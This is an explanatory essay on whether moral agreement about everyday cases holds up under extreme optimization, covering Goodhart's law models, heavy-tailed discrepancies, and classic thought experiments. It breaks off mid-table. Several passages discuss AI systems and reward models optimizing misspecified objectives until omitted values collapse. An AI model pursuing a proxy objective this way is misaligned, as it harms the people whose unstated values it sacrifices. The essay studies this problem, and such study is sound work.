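# Whether moral agreement on ordinary cases survives extreme optimization

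## What the question means

People who disagree about the foundations of morality still agree about many particular cases. They think it is wrong to steal from the poor and good to give to charity, whether they start from scripture, a list of duties or a calculation of everyone's welfare. It is less clear whether they would still agree if a very powerful agent, human or machine, pushed the world as far as possible towards what one of them values. The blogger Scott Alexander raised this doubt in a much-quoted post, *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018).

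Alexander started from research on happiness, where the top-ranked region depends on what researchers ask. The Scandinavian countries lead when people rate their lives on a scale from the worst possible to the best possible, Latin America leads when they report how much positive emotion they feel, and Africa leads when they report how meaningful life is. Alexander thought the word "happiness" still has meaning despite these differences, because everybody agrees that a millionaire who spends his days surfing and playing with his children is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

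Alexander explained this by describing how a child might learn the word. Her parents point to a millionaire and call him happy, then to a prisoner and call him sad. In both examples the ingredients of happiness move together, so she can learn the word without settling how much each ingredient counts. Alexander imagined two people who learned it this way, Mr. Red and Ms. Green. Both say that Costa Rica is obviously happier than North Korea. They disagree about Finland and Costa Rica, because in the essay's simplified picture Finns rate their lives highly but feel less positive emotion, and Costa Ricans the reverse. Red scores Finland 5 and Costa Rica 4, while Green scores Finland 4.5 and Costa Rica 5. Alexander suggested that the two might give the same answer to 99.9% of questions about happiness and never find out that they mean slightly different things by the word.

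The happiness example assumes that the ingredients of happiness rise and fall together across ordinary life. In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, Guzey objects that positive emotion and meaning move in opposite directions, because the most meaningful life is a constant fight against adversity for some important goal, which reduces pleasant feeling. If he is right, people should already disagree about happiness in ordinary cases. That would make happiness a poor example of everyday agreement, but it would give no reason to expect agreement in extreme cases.

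Alexander then extended the argument from happiness to morality. He argued that moral systems are all based on the same everyday cases, which is why charity is good and theft is wrong under all of them. Taken to their limits, however, they lead to very different worlds. Utilitarianism, which tells people to maximize total well-being, ends with a universe tiled with rats on heroin. Religious morality ends with everyone singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Deontology, the morality of rules and duties, ends with everyone a libertarian. These are caricatures, and many utilitarians would reject the one about rats, but the argument requires only that the limits be far apart.

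Alexander built the essay on the metaphor of tails, then doubted it. The metaphor comes from an earlier post by Gregory Lewis, *Why the tails come apart* (2015), about traits that usually go together. A tail is the far end of a distribution, where the rare, very high or very low scores lie. Tennis players with fast serves tend to be good, but the players with the fastest serves on record were not the very best of their time. They were still excellent, whereas a believer would see a universe of euphoric nervous tissue as an abomination rather than a second-best outcome. So Alexander switched to a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains. Every line follows the same track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which train a passenger takes on that stretch. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

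Much of the disagreement about this topic is over which of the two pictures fits. One person's ideal world is slightly disappointing to another if moral views are like tennis skills, but may be horrifying if they are like the trains.

### Ordinary cases, extreme cases and what lies between

An ordinary case is a moral situation that people meet or can easily picture in present life, such as a stolen wallet, a lie to a friend, or a hospital short of beds. An extreme case is an outcome far outside present experience that an agent reaches by pursuing some value as far as it can. Alexander calls these two regions Mediocristan and Extremistan, names he borrowed from the writer Nassim Taleb. The border between them moves over time. Factory farming is an ordinary case today, but two centuries ago nobody had to form a view on it.

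People don't always agree about ordinary cases either. In the comments on a later essay by Joe Carlsmith, one reader argued that Alice's normal choices don't tend to leave a random Bob worse off by Bob's own judgement, whereas Bob might be appalled if Alice became dictator of the universe and filled the galaxies with whatever she liked best. Another reader pointed to politics, where ordinary people in ordinary situations plainly want different things. Both readers are right. Agreement on ordinary cases is high for some questions and poor for others, so a split over an extreme case counts as a breakdown only if the same people agreed more about a comparable ordinary one.

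A value scale is a person's or a theory's scoring of outcomes from worse to better. Hardly anyone carries one around in explicit form, and talk of "Red's scale" is shorthand for the comparisons Red would make. Optimization pressure is how hard an agent searches for, or builds, the outcome that scores highest on its scale. Someone with a slightly odd idea of a good lunch does no harm choosing among a canteen's four dishes, since the oddity will rarely change the choice. Give her a kitchen, unlimited ingredients and a year, and what she serves will show exactly what is odd about her taste. (Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people push hard on the measure, is a close relative.)

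The simplest measure of agreement is pair agreement, the chance that two people drawn at random give the same answer to a case. Suppose a share p of people say yes to a yes/no question. Two random people both say yes with probability p² and both say no with probability (1 − p)², so pair agreement is p² + (1 − p)². If 90% say yes, that comes to 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. If 70% say yes, it is 58%. An even split gives 50%, the minimum for a yes/no question, so 58% is only slightly more agreement than an even split would produce. Pair agreement does not measure how strongly people feel or why they answer as they do.

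### Ranking the best options, and living with someone else's

Writers on this subject often conflate ranking agreement with the loss to the other party, although one doesn't determine the other. Ranking agreement means that two value scales put the same options in the same order, especially near the top. The loss to the other party is how much worse one person's favourite outcome is than a second person's favourite, measured on the second person's scale.

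Red and Green show how the first can fail while the second stays small. They disagree about which country is happiest, but neither has much to fear from the other's choice. If the whole world became like Finland, Green would get 4.5 instead of the 5 she could have had, a loss of a tenth if zero on her scale means worthless. If it became like Costa Rica, Red would lose a fifth.

Two people can also agree on almost every comparison and still want very different outcomes. Imagine that they rank ninety-nine of a hundred possible worlds identically, but the first thinks the remaining world is the best of all and the second thinks it is the worst. They agree on 4,851 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 98%, so their values would look nearly identical in a survey. Yet if the first person gets to choose, the second ends up in the world they ranked last. *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith 2024), the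 essay that drew the comments above, raises a similar worry about classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care about removing suffering. The two groups share thinking styles and even blogging communities, but given full power, the first would build a universe of bliss and the second would prefer an empty one.

Carlsmith's test was how much one person would value the reachable universe after another person had become superintelligent, resolved the inconsistencies in their own motives, and rearranged the galaxies to suit them. He thought a great many humans would produce something far better than a universe of paperclips, the stock example of a worthless result. He also warned against dwelling on the question, since people currently live together partly by never letting anyone have that much power.

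The measured size of the loss depends on what sits at the bottom and top of the scale. Some writers score a future as a share of the best one achievable, and a contributor to a *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* noted that such scores can sound misleading. The present world with all its pain removed might score no higher than a hundred-thousandth, which sounds barren, because the value of the best future is so enormous. A loss of 99.999% could therefore mean a wasteland or a very pleasant planet, and anyone who reports such a number has to say which.

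### How agreement could fail

The simplest way for agreement to fail under optimization is for two people to weigh the same goods differently without noticing. For example, Red might count people's ratings of their lives for 60% of happiness and positive emotion for 40%, while Green does the opposite. They agree whenever one country is ahead on both, as they would with any other positive weights. Their difference can show only when one country is ahead on ratings and the other on emotion. Optimization leads to such trade-offs because an agent that has made every improvement that sacrifices neither good can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. If Red and Green each have 100 units to spend on either good, with no diminishing returns, Red puts everything into life ratings and Green puts everything into positive emotion. Green then values Red's world at 40 and her own at 60, so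 a modest difference in weights leads them to build entirely different worlds, but Green loses only a third of the value she could have had.

A deeper kind of failure arises if the concept has no settled meaning so far from ordinary cases. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* that a word has open texture if there could be something for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or came back from the dead. Nobody who taught or learned the word "cat" ever had to decide whether it covered such an animal. People can fix the vagueness of a word like "tall" by agreeing on a height, but with open texture they don't know in advance where the gap will appear. "Mother" seemed perfectly definite until technology made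 it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it.

Shapiro and Roberts add that speakers can easily repair such a gap once they notice it, by ruling one way or by coining terms like "gestational mother". That is enough for vocabulary but not for deciding what to fill a galaxy with, since Red and Green could coin separate words for their two kinds of happiness and still have to pick one to build. It also matters whether an answer is missing or merely unknown, a distinction that Waismann, according to Ben-Yami (2025), failed to draw properly. If people just don't know the answer, their values on reflection (what they would value after long, informed and careful thought) might come to agree, but nothing guarantees this if there is no answer.

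Differences in weight and gaps in meaning should produce different patterns of verdicts. A person with definite weights gives the same verdict each time. In the discussion of Alexander's essay, a reader posting as gjm suggested that where there is a gap in meaning, the verdict could depend on irrelevant details such as mood, so several copies of the same person might reach different conclusions. Alexander reported something similar in himself. His morality required him to follow the Red Line and the Green Line at once, and after the lines split, both destinations repelled him. An even split in a survey about an extreme case could therefore come from two groups with firm views or from people who are guessing, and pair agreement is 50% in both cases.

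People may also have agreed only on means. Health and money serve almost any aim, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) uses this point to argue against expecting today's consensus to last. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a similar pattern, "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a result without settling the deeper reasons for it. Some want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because a plant may yield a medicine. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, as V. Bradley Lewis retells it, said that supporters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could agree on the rights "provided no one asks us why."

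Sunstein considered this a strength, and it surely is one for courts, since judges must decide quickly and keep working together. But the agreement depends on circumstances, and it can end without anyone changing their mind. Once chemists can design any medicine from scratch and engineers can keep an ecosystem stable with half its species gone, only the people who felt a duty to nature still have their reason for saving the plant.

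### Why all the evidence is indirect

No one has observed an agent powerful enough to carry a value to its limit and then asked the people around it to judge the result. Researchers have only people's answers about ordinary cases, their answers about extreme cases described in a paragraph or two, and the behaviour of much weaker optimizers. Drawing conclusions about extreme optimization from any of these requires an assumption. A mathematical model can show exactly what follows from two value scales, but someone must first assume what shape those scales have in a region where nobody has made a choice. A survey can ask about a galaxy full of bliss, but it records only how people today react to a description of one.

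Such descriptions call for particular caution. *Can thought experiments solve problems of personal identity?* (Meier, 2022) compares two kinds of imaginary case. In a trolley problem, everyone knows how railway switches work, so the story tests only moral judgement. Stories about teleporters and people who divide like amoebas also change the background facts in ways nobody can check, and philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same story for more than three centuries. Meier limited this claim to personal identity, but extreme moral cases look much more like the teleporter than the trolley. People who disagree about one could therefore have different values or be making different guesses about what such a world would be like.

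## The mathematics of two similar value scales under strong selection

Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* explains why the highest scorer on one trait is rarely the highest scorer on a related one. A scatter plot of two correlated traits forms a rough ellipse, which is narrower when the correlation is stronger. Because the top right end of the ellipse is rounded, its highest point lies a little to the left of its rightmost point, so the top scorers on the two traits are usually different people. The same is true of outcomes. If each axis is one person's value scale and each point is a possible world, the highest point is one person's favourite world and the rightmost point is the other's.

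Lewis explained the bulges with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence. (A standard deviation measures spread; on a normal bell curve, about two-thirds of cases lie within one of the average.) Such a small group will probably be unremarkable in conscientiousness. Around 500 people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and at least one of them is likely to be two above average in conscientiousness. That person's total of five is higher than the total of about four expected in the smaller group, so the richest person is probably not the most intelligent.

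Lewis considered a rival explanation, that too much of a useful trait can do harm. Extreme height, for example, might make a basketball player less agile. He guessed that hidden trade-offs like this are common, but he wanted an explanation that didn't depend on them, because in so many different cases the highest scorers on one measure are not the highest on another that correlates with it.

Lewis's geometric version treats each set of scores, measured from its average, as an arrow, and the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. (Lewis wrote "R-square", the square of the correlation, but the formula needs the correlation itself.) At a correlation of 0.5, the angle is sixty degrees, and an option four standard deviations above average on one scale is, on average, two above on the other. Stronger selection widens this gap, but the expected score on the second scale remains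 half the score on the first.

So A and B will probably want different worlds, but how much either would lose by living in the other's world depends on assumptions that the ellipse doesn't show.

### Normal scores

Suppose that A and B score the same options and that their scores have a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ. This is the case where Lewis's ellipse is exact. Each person's scores are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

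*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a technical page on the best of many random draws, gives the probability that the same one of two options scores higher on both scales as 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. With ρ = 0.9, the arcsine is about 1.12 radians, so A and B order a random pair alike about 86% of the time.

Now suppose A chooses the best of a million options. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* approximates the expected top score among n normal draws as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is 4.87 for a million. B's expected score for A's choice is ρ times that, or 4.38. B's own favourite would also have scored about 4.87, so A's choice gives B 90% of the score B could have expected from choosing.

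| Correlation ρ | Pair agreement | B's expected score for A's favourite | Share B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 2.43 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 3.41 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 4.38 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 4.82 | 99% |

B also benefits from more optimization pressure in this model. With a hundred million options, A's expected score for its best option rises to about 5.7 and B's score for that option rises to about 5.1, which is still 90% of A's.

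They seldom share a favourite, though. Sibuya proved in 1960 that the highest scorers on two correlated normal scales become independent as the number of options grows, so the chance of a shared winner shrinks towards zero for any correlation short of perfect. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* reports simulations in which a 50% chance of a shared winner among 190 options requires a correlation of about 0.92. It also calls a shared winner near-impossible among a million options even at 0.95. That is too strong, since a rough numerical integration gives about a one in five chance at 0.9. Even when A and B pick different winners, A's favourite usually ranks high on B's scale. At a correlation of 0.9, it typically scores about 4.38 there, and only about six of the million options score higher, so it typically comes near seventh on B's list.

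Agreement looks weaker if we consider only the best options. If ρ is 0.9 overall, the correlation falls to about 0.54 among the 1% of options that A likes best, and to about 0.42 among A's best one in ten thousand. A post from the American Mathematical Society quotes the statistical writer Abelson, who explains that truncating a variable weakens its correlations but does not systematically change the slope of the regression line, which predicts one score from the other. B's share depends on that slope, so ranking agreement near the top can fade almost to nothing while B's loss stays at a tenth.

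If moral views were like this, there would be little to worry about, and surveys of ordinary cases would be very informative. A researcher who measured pair agreement of 75% could use the table to predict that B would keep about 70% of the available value in a world chosen by A. This prediction assumes that the normal curve still holds for options as extreme as the best of a million, which nobody has checked.

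### Heavy-tailed differences

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied measures that stand in for goals, such as citation counts for good science. They wrote M = G + ξ, where M is the measure somebody maximizes, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. The model applies equally well to two people if M is A's value scale and G is B's. Then ξ is the difference between A's and B's valuations of an option.

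In most of their results, they assumed that ξ is independent of G, and wrote ε² for the ratio of the variance of ξ to the variance of G. The correlation between M and G across all options is then ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), so a small discrepancy means a high correlation. They modeled optimization pressure by keeping only the top fraction α of options as ranked by M, then examined the correlation between M and G among those options. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to about zero, so that further selection on M no longer raises G, and strong if it turns negative, so that further selection lowers G.

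When both G and ξ are normal, the law is very weak. The correlation goes to zero extremely slowly, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang considered selection safe as long as α stays above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). That threshold is the top 12% of options when ρ = 0.9 and about one option in fifty billion when ρ = 0.99.

A discrepancy with an exponential tail is an intermediate case. If G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, it rises with selection and then stops at about 1 − ε√12 when ε is small. Past that point, A keeps finding options it likes better, but B is indifferent to the change.

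Selection begins to do harm when discrepancies follow a power law, in which the probability density of a discrepancy of size x falls off as x to the power −β. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. A power-law quantity that exceeds a high threshold usually exceeds it by a wide margin, which grows in proportion to the threshold. When β = 3.5, for example, the average value above a threshold x is 5x/3. Suppose that A considers only options scoring at least 10. An option that B scores at 0 needs a discrepancy of at least 10 to qualify, and those that qualify average 16.7 on A's scale. An option that B scores at 1 needs a discrepancy of only 9. The discrepancies of those that qualify average 15, so their average score on A's scale is 16. Among the options that qualify, the ones B thinks worthless therefore score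 higher with A, on average, than the ones B thinks excellent. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations with this kind of discrepancy, the expected value of G rises at first, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been with no selection.

From these results they drew a rule of thumb that it may be counterproductive to select a fraction smaller than α = √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, they say, nobody should select less than the top 49%. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the rule is extended to choosing one option in a million, the correlation would have to be within a trillionth of 1.

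The rule is rough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derived it for a goal that has a maximum and small discrepancies with a power-law tail. For correlations below about 0.71, the recommended share of options to select exceeds 100%. The rule can also be far too cautious when B's scale has a heavy tail. In one of their examples, where both tails follow power laws but the discrepancy's tail is thicker, the strong effect sets in only when A picks about one option in four million, although ε is 1/256.

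If the correlation is still 0.9 and B's scores are still normal, but the discrepancy follows a power law with β = 3.5, A's favourite among the same million options will typically score above 90 in units of B's standard deviation. Nearly all of that score is discrepancy. B's expected score for the option is about 0.04, compared with 4.87 for B's own favourite, so B keeps less than 1% of the available value, down from 90% in the normal case. If B chooses instead, A gets an option worth about 5 when one worth more than 90 was available.

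Yet pair agreement in this example is about 93%, higher than the 86% of the normal case with the same correlation. A heavy-tailed discrepancy concentrates most of its variance in a few options. A random pair is unlikely to include one of them, so A and B disagree less often than they would if the discrepancy were normally distributed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a more general version. Suppose the discrepancy is independent of the goal. If its tail is heavy in a slightly strengthened sense and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the goal's expected value returns to its ordinary average as the threshold on the sum rises without limit. If instead the discrepancy's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's expected value also grows without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a blog post on the same mathematics, advises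 against optimizing too hard if the error is heavy-tailed and recommends going "full speed ahead" if it is light-tailed.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for an average result, which would leave B no worse off than if A had chosen at random. Whether that is a disaster depends on the options. The average policy that a parliament might seriously debate is probably tolerable, but the average arrangement of a galaxy's atoms is worthless to everyone.

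#### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Independence is a convenient assumption but probably false for moral views. People who prize religious devotion, for instance, may also discount some of the pleasures that others prize, so the amount A adds to an option's score could depend on B's score for it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed how bad this can get with an example in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same small variance at every value of G, but has a thicker tail where G is lower. The options with enormous discrepancies then tend to be ones with very low B scores, and as optimization for A gets stronger, B's expected score falls without limit.

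Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped independence altogether for two families of distributions and sorted the possible results into four. There is no Goodhart effect if M and G stay correlated and G reaches its maximum. The effect is benign if the correlation fades but G reaches its maximum anyway. It is weak if G stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if G sinks to its minimum. (The last two are stricter than the 2024 definitions, which looked mainly at the correlation.)

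Normal scores are benign, whatever the dependence between goal and discrepancy, as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for B's expected score above a high threshold m is (a + c)m/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of G, b the variance of ξ and c their covariance. For two people whose scales both have a standard deviation of 1, this reduces to ρm, exactly the share in the table above. So it was safe to ignore dependence in the million-option example, which is the benign case in the 2025 result, in which A and B stop agreeing about the order of the best options but B still does very well.

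In their heavy-tailed example, G has an exponential distribution and large discrepancies tend to accompany small values of G, so G sinks towards its minimum of zero as A optimizes. It sinks faster if the discrepancy has a lighter power-law tail, so thicker tails are not always worse for B. Predicting B's loss therefore requires knowing how the two scales depend on each other as well as how heavy the tails are.

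Heavy tails can also help. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that if G has a sufficiently heavier tail than ξ, the correlation among the top options goes to 1. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* found the same effect in a simulation that drew one trait from a Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails, and added normal noise to make the second. When Lewis plotted the results, they fell on a virtually straight line, and the top scorers no longer diverged. Another commenter noted that financial markets show the reverse of the post's pattern, since different sectors are largely uncorrelated in ordinary times but crash together in a crisis. By analogy, people who quarrel about everyday politics might agree perfectly about the worst things that could happen, if what they have in common (a horror of torture, say) grows faster than what divides them.

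El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the mechanism with a small simulation in which a program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already consumed. The measure and the goal score the program in the same way, except that the measure underestimates how strongly past content pulls on the user. Across 100,000 settings of the program, the two correlate at 0.8. The best setting for the goal scores 56,539 on the goal, while the setting that scores highest on the measure scores only 986 on the goal. The two scales contain the same ideal of a satisfied user and differ over a single fact, so people who share their values completely could lose as much to each other through a mistaken belief. El-Mhamdi and Hoang picked the numbers themselves, so the simulation isn't compelling evidence about the real world, and they didn't regard it as such. It does show that a heavy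 tail can arise without being put in by hand, since this one came from feedback between the program and the user.

### An omitted ingredient

In the examples so far, options arrive at random and A picks among them. An agent that instead builds its favourite outcome has limited resources, so whatever it gives to one thing it takes from another. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* distinguishes this from the statistical problem and sums it up as "use the atoms for something else". This competition for resources can ruin B even without heavy tails.

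Suppose A and B have nine units to divide among three goods, such as comfort, friendship and freedom. B values a division by multiplying the three amounts. A multiplies only the amounts of comfort and friendship, because A never thought about freedom. An equal split of (3, 3, 3) is worth 9 to A and 27 to B, and it is the best possible division on B's scale. A prefers (4.5, 4.5, 0), which is worth 20.25 to A and nothing to B.

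As long as nobody can change the amount of freedom, B's value is A's value multiplied by a constant. The two agree on every comparison, so pair agreement is 100%, and they might never discover that their values differ. Some fairly ambitious projects also suit them both. Starting from (1, 1, 1) with six idle units, A puts all six into comfort and friendship and reaches (4, 4, 1), which raises B's value from 1 to 16. Once the idle units run out, A takes the last unit of freedom and splits it between the other two goods. This raises A's value by about a quarter and reduces B's to zero.

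This result depends heavily on the product rule, which makes each good essential. Under other rules, the same move from (3, 3, 3) to (4.5, 4.5, 0) lowers B's score much less.

| How B combines the three goods | B's value at (3, 3, 3) | B's value at (4.5, 4.5, 0) | Share B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Adds their square roots | 5.20 | 4.24 | 82% |
| Multiplies them | 27 | 0 | 0% |

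When the goods are simply added, they can replace one another without limit, so B's score includes no extra penalty for the complete absence of one. With square roots, each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The absence of freedom then lowers B's score, but comfort and friendship make up for most of the loss.

The result also depends on A leaving out the third good completely. If A instead multiplies all three goods but raises freedom to a power below 1, freedom counts for less without being ignored. With a power of 0.5, the best outcome on A includes 1.8 units of freedom and retains 86% of the value on B. With a power of 0.1 it retains 29%, and with 0.01 only 3%. In this example, a moderate difference in weight causes a moderate loss, and nearly all the value is lost only when A gives freedom almost no weight. For moral views, this makes it more important to know whether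 people value the same goods than whether they rank them in the same order.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves general results about this kind of omission. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and a robot pursues an objective that mentions only some of the attributes. The first theorem is that if the robot's optimization converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could trade some of it for more of a mentioned one and score higher, so the optimization would not yet have converged. The move to (4.5, 4.5, 0) is an example, with A in the robot's place.

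Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell pointed out that this needn't be bad for the person, because an unmentioned attribute might have an acceptable minimum. Their main theorem gives the exact conditions under which optimization drives the person's utility below any given level. Some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough, and, for any standard of what is tolerable, the set of states that are both achievable and at least tolerable must be compact. Compactness is a technical property, which they loosely translate as meaning that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. When these conditions hold, the person loses out regardless of which attributes the robot's objective mentions or how the robot optimizes it.

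They also identified a fairly ordinary situation that satisfies the compactness condition. Each attribute contributes separately to the person's utility and to the resources used, a further unit of any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute increases. The square-root row of the table also has diminishing returns, but B keeps 82% there because the third good can't go below zero. The theorem needs a neglected attribute that can fall far below zero. Music can't fall below none, but freedom from pain has no obvious lower limit, or at least a very distant one. Ignoring music would therefore leave B with a duller world, but an agent that ignored pain might leave B with a world much worse than an empty one.

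One of their examples resembles the case of (1, 1, 1). A recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the designer values the sum of the four. Limited resources cap the sum of their squares, so each further gain in an attribute uses more resources than the last. If the system optimizes only revenue and engagement, total value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens for every other pair.

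The theorems assume that the objective never changes and that the robot may alter anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that if the robot must keep the attributes its objective omits exactly as they are, every gain on its objective is also a gain for the person. In the nine-unit example, A and B can agree to let A optimize as hard as A likes as long as freedom stays unchanged. But they would have to know that freedom is the good in dispute. An agent that doesn't know which attributes matter would have to avoid disturbing a very large number of them, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard to arrange.

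Optimizing for a value scale that includes something extra can do as much damage as optimizing for one that leaves something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a system that learns what to pursue from human judgements about which situations are good. People value some situations for themselves and others for what they lead to, and the usual learning method mixes the two. In the paper's central example, even a slight mixture leads the optimized system to the worst available result. Suppose A likes money very slightly for its own sake, while B likes it only for what it buys. In ordinary life they behave identically, because both earn money and spend it, but with enough optimization A might keep the money instead of spending it.

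### Measuring tails and combinations in people

The loss to the other party thus depends on the shape of the tails and on how goods combine. Agreement on ordinary cases can be high whatever the tails look like and however the goods combine. In the examples above, pair agreement was lowest for normal scores, where B kept the most, and perfect for the omitted good, where B kept nothing. This does not mean that agreement is a bad sign, since other numbers would have produced a different order, but B could not have used a survey of everyday cases to predict which of these situations to expect.

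Nobody appears to have measured whether human moral values have heavy or skewed tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list as an open question whether human values are likely to have skewed tails, with one side heavier than the other, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in real applications.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from Kwa and colleagues, who examined two reward models, programs trained on human ratings to score AI-written text. They had one model score 30,000 strings of random text and the other score both random strings and 16,000 passages written by a language model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although one plot for the random strings was ambiguous. This is mild evidence that the scores have light tails, but it doesn't directly measure the errors, meaning the gap between the scores and what people want. Kwa and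 colleagues thought that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't guarantee them, and they doubted that the errors are independent of true value. The test also covered only passages of text, which are very different from possible futures for the galaxy.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that for advanced AI the tail can't be known beforehand. Nobody can write down the true goal as a formula, so nobody can work out how the discrepancy behaves far from the data or where optimization will start to do harm. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default, because the discrepancy could grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves free. The theorems they rely on cover particular families of distributions, so the default is their judgement about which family the world resembles. The situation is slightly better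 for A and B than for an engineer who can't write down the goal, since researchers can at least describe an outcome to both and ask what they think.

Ordinary comparisons, however many, reveal only the order in which a person ranks options, which doesn't determine how heavy the tail of their scores is. For example, squaring all of A's positive scores would make A's upper tail much heavier without changing any of A's choices. To measure a tail, researchers would have to establish how much better one outcome is than another, perhaps by asking which gambles over those outcomes people would accept. They would also have to decide which options to include and how often each kind should come up, because the same person's scores can have a light tail across the policies in a party manifesto and a heavy one across everything physics allows.

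The way goods combine looks easier to study. A researcher can ask whether any amount of comfort would make up for losing all freedom, and the answer separates people who multiply goods from people who add them, at least in what they say. But the question has to name the good at stake, so this method misses any good that an optimizer would sacrifice if neither the researcher nor the respondent has thought of it.

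## Philosophical arguments about moral agreement in extreme cases

Philosophers have long asked questions like the one about comfort and freedom. They invent situations with plenty of one good and little of another, where theories that recommend much the same conduct in daily life must give conflicting recommendations. Three of these situations have become standard tests for theories that tell people to maximize well-being.

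### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more well-being out of any resource than people do. Suppose a loaf of bread gives a hungry person one unit of well-being and gives the monster a hundred. Utilitarians who care only about total well-being must give the monster the loaf and eventually everything else, including the people themselves if it would gain enough from eating them. In ordinary life the same theory usually favours sharing, because a hungry person gains more from a loaf than someone who has already eaten, but the monster's gain from each loaf doesn't shrink as it eats more.

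Nozick meant the utility monster as an objection to utilitarianism. Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the monster's life would have to be millions of times better than any life we know, and that nobody can imagine such a life even dimly. If he was right, people's horror at the case is weak evidence about what they value.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives some reason to take very intense experiences seriously. It quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy he found in love, and Dostoevsky, who valued a few seconds of epileptic bliss at ten years of life or more. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect both men of exaggerating. But Russell and Dostoevsky had very similar brains, and a larger or differently built mind might feel things that neither of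 them could. In a preliminary survey the essay cites, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This hints that the intensity of feelings has a heavy tail, but it doesn't show that moral judgements have one.

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1996 that the problem raised by the utility monster extends well beyond utilitarianism, and *The train to crazy town*, an essay on such puzzles, explains why. Suppose a theory can compare every pair of options and counts well-being as one value among several. Suppose also that option A beats option B on everything else, such as rights, fairness and loyalty to family, and that we keep adding well-being to B. Either B eventually wins, so that enough well-being outweighs everything else, or each addition counts for less and less and no amount is ever enough. People who believe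 that scale and other values both matter can avoid this choice only while the numbers stay small, as they do in everyday life.

One can escape by denying that every two options can be compared. The essay favours this answer, with a little over 60% confidence. Cowen himself suggested to MacAskill in an interview that utilitarian reasoning works for questions like rent control and tariffs but stops making sense for the whole of nature or for infinite worlds. MacAskill answered that moral reasoning should be more ambitious. If Cowen is right, some extreme cases resemble Waismann's gigantic cat, and people who disagree about them may have no definite values in those cases to disagree about.

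### The experience machine

Nozick's book also describes the experience machine, which stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She chooses her experiences in advance and, once inside, believes they are real. If a life is only as good as it feels, she should plug in. Nozick thought people would refuse because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. This distinction seldom matters in daily life, where people who feel that they have friends, for example, usually do.

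Most philosophers side with Nozick. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of professional philosophers, 77% would not enter the machine and 13% would. Asked separately about well-being, 13% favoured hedonism or a similar view on which only experience counts, 19% favoured the satisfaction of desires, and 53% favoured an "objective list" of goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that improve a life whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts* later raised the question of whether the survey should have asked if entering was rational. The answers might have differed, since someone could think the machine offers a better life and still be too frightened to enter.

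The same survey included ordinary moral questions, which allows a rough comparison. The pair agreement figures below include only philosophers who chose one of the two sides.

| Question | Larger side | Smaller side | Pair agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
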